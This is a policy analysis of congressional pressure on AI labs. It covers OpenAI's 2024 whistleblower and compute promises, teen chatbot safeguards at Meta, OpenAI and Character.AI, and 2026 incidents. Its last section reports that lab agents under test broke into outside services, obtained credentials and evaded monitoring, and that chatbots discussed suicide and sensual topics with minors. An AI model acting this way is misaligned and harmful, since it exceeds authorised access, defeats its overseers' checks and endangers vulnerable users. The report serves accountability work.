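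About a week after Vox's report, OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the non-disparagement clause. The release excluded mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. OpenAI also removed the clause from future contracts. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against staff who raised safety concerns.

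In an open letter on 4 June, current and former staff of AI companies asked for anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators. They also asked companies to stop punishing people who go public, as Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* recounts. In early July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, that they had filed a complaint about the company's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

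On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. All three letters from Congress cite this article, so the legislators were responding to concerns that employees and journalists had raised.

### The senators' questions and OpenAI's answers

On 22 July, Brian Schatz, three other Democratic senators and the independent Angus King sent Altman a letter with 12 questions and asked for answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI did not have to reply, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did so on 31 July. The table lists the senators' main requests and Kwon's answers.

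| What the senators asked | What OpenAI answered | Where the promise stood in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research? | Yes, and the promise covers safety work across the company | OpenAI has apparently published no figures, and the four years it gave itself end in July 2027 |
| Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual | No enforcement has come to light |
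| Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as a bar on selling their shares? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not do so | The promise on equity stands, but Kwon made none about share sales |
| How can staff raise concerns, and does OpenAI forbid retaliation? | Staff have an anonymous hotline, and the employee handbook forbids retaliation | OpenAI has made its policy public and widened it |
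| Do independent experts test models before release? | More than 100 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o | OpenAI still uses outside testers |
| Will the US government get the next model before release? | OpenAI is moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | The two signed in August 2024, and the institute's successor still evaluates frontier models |

The question about share sales concerned a weakness in OpenAI's concession. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a "tender offer", in which the company lets staff sell to investors. A former employee whom OpenAI excluded from these offers would keep the equity but struggle to sell it. The senators asked specifically about this tactic, and Kwon did not answer the question but repeated that OpenAI did not cancel equity. The omission is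 odd, because the company had already told its staff something about including former employees and would have given up little by making a clear promise.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports that Kwon's answer also included the exception for mutual agreements. Altman left it out the next day when he wrote that OpenAI had voided the terms for current and former employees. The senators therefore got a more exact statement than the public did, although the exception dated from May.

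Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wanted documents from OpenAI more than assurances. His staff asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July, and Grassley (2024) put three questions in writing on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of requests employees had made to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations. He was then the ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, so he could not issue a subpoena.

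OpenAI responded to Grassley in the press through a spokesperson, who said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents. But Grassley's office said it had not received the agreements it wanted, according to a Washington Post article carried in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and House member, sent the third letter on 8 August. They went through the statements in Kwon's reply one by one and asked for evidence, with much more specific questions than those in the first round. Kwon had mentioned the hotline, so they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. He had cited the employee handbook, so they asked for every version since January 2022 and whether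 the handbook or the employment contract prevailed if the two conflicted. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan.

Warren and Trahan also asked for the messages that OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, which could help show what the legislators changed. Kwon had said that OpenAI followed up its May announcement and revised the relevant documents in July. In the same month, news of the SEC complaint came out on the 13th, Grassley's staff made their first request on the 19th, and the senators sent their letter on the 22nd. After that letter, OpenAI posted on X about revising the contracts, "possibly in response", according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

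Legislators probably affected only this second round of changes to the contracts, if they had any effect at all. But a complaint to a regulator that can impose fines gave OpenAI's lawyers at least as good a reason to revise the documents. AIWI knows of no public outcome of that complaint.

### A fifth of which computers?

The promise of computing power, which the industry calls compute, was the one most likely to cost OpenAI a lot of money. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

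Later in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI described the promise a little differently, saying the compute would go, over four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. A year later, Kwon told the senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

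The second passage partly supports Kwon, since OpenAI never said that the Superalignment team would get all of the compute. But he also broadened the compute's purpose from superintelligence alignment, which is research on controlling systems that did not yet exist, to "AI safety". That can include teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell its products. Counting that work makes it much easier to devote a fifth of the compute to safety.

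Kwon's wording fit a change of direction that OpenAI had already announced. When Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. So Kwon may have fairly described OpenAI's plans in 2024, though he misstated what it had promised in 2023.

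Press reports suggest that the Superalignment team got very little compute. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn that its share never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Most of these sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, took part in the board's failed attempt to fire Altman. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

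Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

Even so, these reports don't strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it never defined how it would count. One of Kahn's sources gave several possible readings. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The company might have meant 20 units every year (80 in total), 5 units a year (20 in total), or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth. A first-year allocation of 1 or 2 units falls far short under the first two readings but is on schedule under the third. The fourth year runs to July 2027, so OpenAI can still claim to be keeping its promise.

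The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kwon kept this limit in his letter by writing "had secured". Altman dropped it the next day, when he wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported. If OpenAI's compute quadruples, 20% of the old amount is only 5% of the new total, so a reader of Altman's post would expect four times as much as Kwon had promised.

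The senators had made this vagueness easier. They also wrote of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" without specifying a date. They asked the company to describe its steps if it planned to honour the promise, and to give the percentage it was actually spending only if it did not. Kwon said that OpenAI was upholding the promise and gave no percentage. A better question would have been how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it had gone to safety since then, and which projects it was counting as safety work.

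Compute is also of little use without researchers. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) had left by late August 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have given a public accounting since Kwon's assurance. Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a much less definite commitment than a fifth of its compute.

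### A public policy on raising concerns

OpenAI's rules for staff who want to report a problem changed more clearly. Kwon's letter described a system that already existed. He said the anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, dated from March 2024, though the company now says April. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later, probably in October 2024. The online copy is marked with that date (OpenAI, 2024), about ten weeks after the letters. AIWI gives April as the publication date, which would rule out any influence from Congress, but Warren and Trahan were still asking for OpenAI's internal rules in August.

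The policy forbade retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, but it was of limited use to legislators. It protected reports to agencies that enforce the law, such as the SEC, but did not mention Congress. It also treated disagreement over a product launch as a business matter to be raised with the team responsible, so an employee who thought OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4o would probably have ended up taking the complaint to the team it was about.

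OpenAI fixed much of this in January 2026. Its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026) lists Congress among the outside authorities that staff may approach without telling the company first. It also provides a separate process for AI safety concerns, including those where nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and can refer them to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, though OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The company still treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, so it has not granted what the June open letter sought for people who go public.

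The letters probably did not cause the 2026 revision. California's SB 53 had just come into force, and OpenAI refers to it in the new text. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* also mentions the EU's AI Act and similar steps by Anthropic.

The evidence is stronger that the letters contributed to OpenAI publishing its whistleblowing policy in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey from November 2025, OpenAI reported a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI still kept theirs private. OpenAI was also the lab that Congress had questioned about whistleblowers. But it had faced the scandal over exit agreements too, and might have published the policy simply to repair its reputation with staff. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. Either way, employees, journalists and legislators can now hold OpenAI to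 the published text, although AIWI warns that an internal policy does not normally give staff enforceable rights.

### The September hearing

On 17 September 2024, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, held a hearing with four witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director; William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff; Margaret Mitchell, formerly a research scientist at Google; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a California technology policy group. Unlike the letters, the hearing was a committee proceeding, but nobody from OpenAI's management had to answer questions there.

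The hearing gave senators information that the company had not volunteered. In July, Schatz and his colleagues had asked whether OpenAI employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity, and Kwon's reply did not settle the question. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told the subcommittee that security "was not prioritized" there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) focuses on how differently people inside and outside the leading AI companies talk about the technology.

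Tracing any decision at OpenAI to this testimony is difficult. The company published its policy on raising concerns the following month, but by then its own staff, the SEC complainants and three groups of legislators had all made the same demand. The hearing may have led the company to publish sooner.

### Commitments or restatements?

The table applies the five checks to the changes that OpenAI made or announced in 2024.

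| Change | Timing | Specificity | Cost | Persistence | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from non-disparagement terms, May | Fails: two months too early | Passes | Low | Passes so far | Fails: Vox's report and the anger of staff are enough |
| Revision of contract documents, July | Unclear: same month as the first requests | Passes | Low | Passes so far | Unclear: the SEC complaint could explain it |
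| Restated compute promise, 31 July | Passes | Partly: no figures | None | Unclear | Passes: the senators had asked for it |
| Agreement on government testing, August | Probably fails: talks were already under way | Passes | Moderate | Passes | Fails: Anthropic signed too |
| Published policy on raising concerns, October | Probably passes | Partly: legislators had asked for the rules, not for publication | Low | Passes, and OpenAI later widened it | Unclear: staff wanted reform too |

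The agreement on government testing is the change that mattered most for the models themselves. The senators had asked OpenAI to let US agencies test its next foundation model before release, and on 29 August the US AI Safety Institute announced an agreement that gave it such access. Altman had written on 1 August, ten days after the senators' letter, that his team "has been working" with the institute on the terms, so the talks probably began before the letter. Anthropic, which had not received that letter, signed a similar agreement on the same day as OpenAI. Warren and Trahan had asked whether the institute would be able to delay or stop a release. The announcement covered access and joint research but mentioned no such power.

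Some people would still say that the letters secured commitments. Before July, much of what OpenAI had conceded was scattered across posts on X, memos to staff and remarks to reporters. Then a senior executive put it in a signed letter to five senators. Warren and Trahan could quote that letter a week later and ask for proof, and anyone can compare it with what OpenAI has done since. On this view, it is also a good sign that OpenAI replied two weeks before the deadline.

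The opposite view is that the senators mostly got OpenAI to restate its existing positions. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, called their requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the old contracts on staff. He wanted hearings and an investigation, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). A quick reply could even suggest that the letters changed little, because a company can answer fast when it only has to describe past decisions.

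The second view fits the evidence better. OpenAI had given up the non-disparagement terms before anyone in Congress is known to have asked, and it was already negotiating over government access. On compute, it answered with a looser promise than its 2023 one. The legislators most plausibly achieved a written record, perhaps some of July's changes to the contracts, and a contribution to the published policy. These required little of OpenAI, but they may well have mattered to an employee deciding whether to speak.

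The record would be more informative if OpenAI had supplied the numbers that Warren and Trahan requested. Kwon's description of the hotline would fit one that receives fifty reports, ten of which reach the board, but it would also fit one that nobody uses.

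## Did hearings about chatbots and teenagers change the labs' product rules?

In August and September 2025, Meta and OpenAI announced new limits on how their chatbots treat teenagers, in one case a few hours before a Senate hearing on the subject. This looks like better evidence of influence than the letters of 2024, most of which asked for things OpenAI had already conceded. But within about a month, the companies also faced a new lawsuit by bereaved parents, a damaging leak, demands from state attorneys general and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so the exact order of events is important in judging what prompted the new limits.

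### Meta's rules on "sensual" chats

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Dawn carried the report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, as Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* also reports.

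Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day. The investigation came too late to have caused the removal, and Hawley didn't claim that it had. In a press release, Senator Hawley's office (2025) complained that Meta had retracted parts of the document only after it "got CAUGHT".

Legislators had questioned Meta about its chatbots before. Ed Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in September 2023, and Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote in April 2025, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn later complained at a hearing that they "didn't get anything from them worth anything" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The permissive rules remained in place after both letters. The senators presumably did not know that the document containing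 the rules existed, so they couldn't ask about its wording. Reuters could ask, and Meta evidently preferred deleting the passages to defending them.

Hawley's (2025) letter was much more specific than the earlier ones. He told Meta to preserve its records and to produce every draft of the rules, its safety reviews and its incident logs by 19 September. He also asked for documents showing who had decided to remove the passages, when and why. These would show the timing better than any press report. Meta turned over some material, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, but the subcommittee does not seem to have published an account of the decision.

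Meta announced its next change after Hawley's investigation began. In late August, the company said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual content with teenagers. By then, another group of senators had written to Zuckerberg, on 19 August, and 44 attorneys general had sent a joint letter to AI companies. Hawley's inquiry may have contributed, but attorneys general can sue, so Meta had at least as much reason to worry about them.

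Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, soon checked whether the chatbots behaved any better. On 16 September, the group's Robbie Torney told the subcommittee that in tests using accounts registered to 14-year-olds, Meta AI had offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide. He said it was still giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before the hearing. Meta had announced the retraining less than three weeks earlier and may not have finished it, but teenagers were using the chatbot in the meantime.

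Meta went further in the following months. On 17 October it promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would withdraw the characters from all teenagers until a new version was ready, though teenagers could still use its general assistant. Meta was then only days from a trial in New Mexico, whose attorney general accused it of failing to protect children. The trial is a more obvious reason for the timing than Hawley's letter, which was sent five months earlier.

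### The hearing of September 2025

Hawley's investigation did not include OpenAI at first. The company's troubles began when Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide in April 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him towards it. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Publishes its plans for users in distress |
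| 2 September | | Promises parental controls within a month |
| Early September | California's attorney general opens an investigation | |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to provide information about their chatbots | |
| 16 September | The Senate subcommittee hears from bereaved parents | Announces age prediction, stricter rules for under-18s and "blackout hours" that morning |
| 18 September | Hawley demands documents by 17 October | |
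| 29 September | | Launches parental controls |
| 20 January 2026 | | Begins to roll out age prediction |
| 18 August 2026 | | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |

The lawsuit, or the death behind it, affected OpenAI's timetable before the hearing did. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company said it had meant to wait until after its next major update, but was writing sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised that parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off some features and receive a warning if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. OpenAI said it had begun building such tools earlier in the year. Outsiders can't verify this, but the company made the promise two weeks before the hearing.

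The hearing was set for 2:30 p.m. on 16 September. Hawley had invited Zuckerberg and executives of other companies, but they declined. Three parents testified: Matthew Raine; Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after long conversations on Character.AI; and an anonymous mother whose son was in residential care. Raine said parental controls were "the very, very minimum" and that a chatbot should never discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor. Garcia wanted companies to keep under-18s off chatbots entirely.

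By then OpenAI had published two posts that answered some of these demands. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and would treat a user as under 18 when in doubt. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

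The other post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), described parental controls in general as something the company had "previously shared", but called blackout hours, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, "a new control we're adding". The 2 September post had not listed blackout hours or mentioned age prediction. OpenAI therefore added both to its public plans in the fortnight when the attorney general, the FTC and the subcommittee were all turning their attention to the company.

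### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI met its deadline for parental controls, which *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced on 29 September. OpenAI renamed blackout hours "quiet hours". Parents can use the controls only if the teenager agrees to link accounts. The teenager can unlink them later, but the parent then gets a notification. OpenAI conceded that a determined user could get around the guardrails.

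The controls also fell short of one of Altman's promises. He had said without qualification that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts. At launch, OpenAI could notify only parents who had linked their accounts to their teenager's. It did so after a small team had reviewed the case, unless the parents had opted out. The company was still working out when to call emergency services.

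Age prediction matters more for such teenagers because it does not depend on their parents. The system took four months to arrive. OpenAI said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it was rolling the system out on its consumer plans and would do so in the European Union some weeks later.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build age prediction. Altman wrote on the day of the hearing that adults who asked for flirtatious talk should get it, and a company can offer that more safely if it knows which users are adults. Babu (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI's head of applications expected an "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. Age prediction could therefore have helped OpenAI sell a less restricted product to adults while tightening the one for teenagers. OpenAI might well have built the system without a hearing, though perhaps later.

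The measures were still in place eleven months after the hearing, and OpenAI had extended them. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate version that is now the default for users who give an age of 13 to 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18. This version must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can also get notifications about eating disorders. OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from teenagers. Outsiders can compare the results from one model to the next, although OpenAI runs the tests itself.

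Some features of the teen version of ChatGPT resemble what witnesses asked for in 2025. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted chatbots to remind young users frequently that they are not human, and the teen version does this. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires such reminders for minors who use companion chatbots, so the change may owe more to that law than to the Senate testimony. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI still faced legal action over its dealings with young people, including the Raines' case.

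### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. It isn't a frontier lab, but Hawley's subcommittee was investigating it as well. On 28 October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The next day, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then.

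The bill's introduction cannot have prompted the decision by itself, because one day is too short for a company to plan the removal of its main feature from a class of users. Character.AI may have known the bill was coming. It had also received a document request from Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025) in September and an order from the FTC a week before that. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators.

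Garcia had sued Character.AI a year earlier, and the company had kept offering teenagers open-ended chat, so the first lawsuit was evidently not enough to bring about a ban. The pressure of autumn 2025 therefore seems important, though by then more families had sued and a judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which licenses its technology, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

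Character.AI's ban was a much larger concession than Meta's in August or OpenAI's in September, because both of those companies kept teenagers as chatbot users. Character.AI also had more to fear from the bill, since companions were its whole business. In the pre-emption model, a company gives up more when a law is likely and would hurt it badly. The ban's protection depends on whether the company can recognise teenagers who claim to be adults.

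### How the changes fare on the five checks

| Change | Timing | Specificity | Cost | Persistence | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta deletes passages from its rules, August 2025 | Fails: before Hawley wrote | Passes | Low | Unclear | Fails: Reuters' questions are enough |
| Meta retrains its chatbots, late August | Passes | Passes | Low | Unclear: failures in September tests | Unclear: the attorneys general wrote too |
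| Meta withdraws AI characters from teenagers, January 2026 | Passes, but five months later | Passes | Moderate | Unclear: Meta called it temporary | Probably fails: a trial was about to start |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Probably fails: promised two weeks before the hearing | Passes | Low | Passes | Fails: the Raines' lawsuit is enough |
| OpenAI's blackout hours | Passes | Partly | Low | Passes | Unclear |
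| OpenAI's age prediction | Probably passes, though work may have begun earlier | Passes | Moderate, with a commercial benefit | Passes | Unclear: FTC, California and "adult mode" |
| Character.AI's ban | Passes for the hearing, but not for the bill | Passes | High | Unclear | Unclear: lawsuits and the FTC |

The hearing is most likely to have influenced the blackout hours and the date when OpenAI announced age prediction, but the attorneys general are a strong alternative explanation for both. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not yet decided whether to let OpenAI restructure, and the company wanted their approval far more than it wanted a quiet hearing. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it named both attorneys general among the policymakers it had worked with but did not mention the subcommittee.

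### Announcements on the eve of a hearing

Critics accused OpenAI of timing its announcement to lessen the hearing's impact. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called this "a fairly common tactic" and said Meta used it all the time (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*). In a statement the same day, Fairplay (2025) argued that OpenAI also hoped to stall regulation. Hawley said drily that Altman's post had appeared that morning "just coincidentally".

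OpenAI very probably timed its announcement deliberately. But a change made for publicity can still protect people, and OpenAI did deliver the controls and age prediction it had announced. Torney, who had testified at the hearing, called the controls "a good starting point" in the company's launch post. The announcement does not seem to have placated the senators. Hawley widened his investigation two days later, and the GUARD Act followed within six weeks.

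Golin's criticism of the announcement's content is stronger. OpenAI could choose which concessions to make and describe them in its own terms before any parent spoke. Golin pointed out that the company had said nothing about limiting the data it collected from teenagers or making ChatGPT less human-like. At the end of September OpenAI let parents keep a teenager's conversations out of model training, but it did not introduce its new limits on human-like behaviour until August 2026. Legislators could test such an announcement by asking for a launch date for each item and then checking what the company has released.

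### Why product rules are easier to move

The harm in these cases was easy to see, as it had been with Instagram Kids. Raine could read his son's conversations to the senators. Common Sense Media could check a company's claims by opening an account as a 14-year-old, but outsiders have no similar way to check claims about a training run.

The fixes also required fairly small sacrifices from the labs. A lab can restrict what a chatbot says to minors without delaying its next model, while keeping most of its revenue from adults. By contrast, halting a model's training, as OpenAI did in 2026, delays work the whole company depends on.

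Bipartisan agreement added to the pressure on companies. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that child safety online was one of the few issues that united the Judiciary Committee. Companies therefore could not count on a change of majority to end the pressure. But agreement in the Senate does not guarantee a law, and Blumenthal recalled that the Kids Online Safety Act had passed there by 91 votes to 3 and then stalled in the House.

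The senators doubted that questions from Congress would be enough. Durbin wanted to let victims sue AI companies under federal law, and Hawley said the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury". Their view fits what happened at OpenAI, which promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued.

Raine had also asked OpenAI for a bigger concession, which was to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or immediately withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son used. He repeated the complaint that the company had rushed that model's safety testing. OpenAI did not say in its posts that day how long it tests a model before release, and it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, by which time it had newer models to replace it.

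## How fully did OpenAI and Anthropic answer Congress about the 2026 security incidents?

In August and September 2026, members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for evidence of how their agents had misbehaved during internal tests. Both companies replied to the first letters, but neither released its logs or said how often its models had overstepped their limits. Legislators depend on what the companies agree to share, because the evidence is on the companies' own servers.

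The requests concerned several incidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested internally broke into Hugging Face and accessed accounts on four other services, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said that models from both companies had also taken unauthorised actions online during its tests.

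### Forty questions

Ogles and Ramirez made the first formal request on 31 July, asking OpenAI for a briefing. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they said they were worried that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice its agents' activity in real time. They also pointed out that the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model can stop defenders from using it to investigate an attack, a problem mostly absent from later letters. It is unclear whether the briefing took place.

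A few days later, 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the break-in. They wrote that the company might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). From then on, OpenAI's lawyers had to consider that anything the company told Congress might help someone sue it.

Casar and Matsui sent OpenAI a letter on 10 August, and 22 members signed a counterpart to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic got 17 numbered questions and OpenAI 23, many with several parts. The lawmakers asked both companies to release the logs publicly by 24 August.

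The questions were much more specific than those OpenAI had received in 2024. In their letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the members listed what the company should count as unauthorised action by a model in internal use: leaving a sandbox (a sealed testing environment), entering a system without permission, obtaining credentials, evading monitoring or changing its own permissions. With these actions listed, OpenAI could not easily lower its count by narrowing the definition. The members also asked how many of these events OpenAI had reported to a government agency, an affected company or the public.

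The members also asked whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. They said that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework prescribes. OpenAI justified this by saying the model lacked long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work for long periods without human help, but it had also admitted that it had no robust tests for that ability. The members asked what OpenAI would do now that its agents had spent days on the internet by themselves.

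The letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), challenged the company's explanation of its incidents. Anthropic had classed them as operational failures, not as alignment failures, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, because it said the models had wrongly believed that the internet they had reached was simulated. The published evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' written reasoning. But Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members therefore asked whether Anthropic had tested the belief another way, for instance by rerunning the models under changed conditions.

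This question shows that legislators with good technical advice can challenge a lab's interpretation of an incident as well as ask for facts. To answer it, an executive would have had to consult the researchers who did the analysis.

### What the companies sent back

Anthropic replied on the deadline, 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, five days after publishing a technical report on the Hugging Face incident. It may have waited so it could refer to the report.

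Reuters saw OpenAI's letter and described it in an article that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that it would monitor more closely which tools its models used and what steps they took. The company had also made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests.

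OpenAI had already described the shutdown plan in its own report, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out. OpenAI eventually wants systems that stop a severe problem without human help. For now, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

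OpenAI also referred the members to material that was already public, including a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

Casar called both replies "insufficient" on 2 September and asked for full answers by 15 September. In his letter to OpenAI, he listed nine matters that the company had not settled (Casar, 2026). He told Anthropic that it had failed to answer a majority of the questions fully (Casar, 2026).

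The table below compares the replies on the main questions. It relies heavily on the account of Casar, who is not a neutral judge. A week later, he was preparing to sponsor a House bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

| What the members asked | OpenAI | Anthropic |
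|---|---|---|
| Will the company release the logs? | It sent none | It sent none |
| When did the incident happen, and when did the company notice? | Answered by pointing to published reports | Answered in outline: the first incident was in April, and the review that found it began on 23 July |
| Did anyone see early signs or give a warning? | Answered in part by its published report: a team saw unauthorised communication between agents in late May | Not fully answered |
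| How often in the past year has an internally deployed model overstepped its limits? | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Has the company found every unauthorised action? | Unanswered | Not fully answered: it reviewed 141,006 runs, but Casar could not tell which models and period they covered |
| How did the company classify the models under its safety framework? | Unanswered | Not asked |
| What task prompts did the models receive, and how did the test score them? | Answered in part by published reports, which describe both but reproduce neither | Not fully answered |
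| What did the company tell the government? | Unanswered | Largely unanswered |
| What will prevent a recurrence? | Answered in part: new monitoring and limits on internet access, but no guarantee | Answered in part: it said its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, but gave no guarantee |

Casar's nine items for OpenAI come from nine of the 23 numbered questions, but he presented them as examples, so OpenAI may not have answered the other fourteen. Some of the nine were harder to satisfy than others. No company could honestly guarantee that such an incident would never happen again, so OpenAI's silence on that point is weak evidence of how open it was. But OpenAI must know how it classified its models under its own framework, and it could have given the level and the date in one sentence.

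The most important gap in both replies is the lack of a count of incidents. A count would help show whether the summer's incidents were rare accidents or just the ones that became public. OpenAI came closest to giving one in a footnote that acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not count or describe them. Perhaps neither company had a reliable number. If so, it would have been useful for Congress to know that the labs could not measure the problem they were promising to fix.

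### Reasons to withhold the logs

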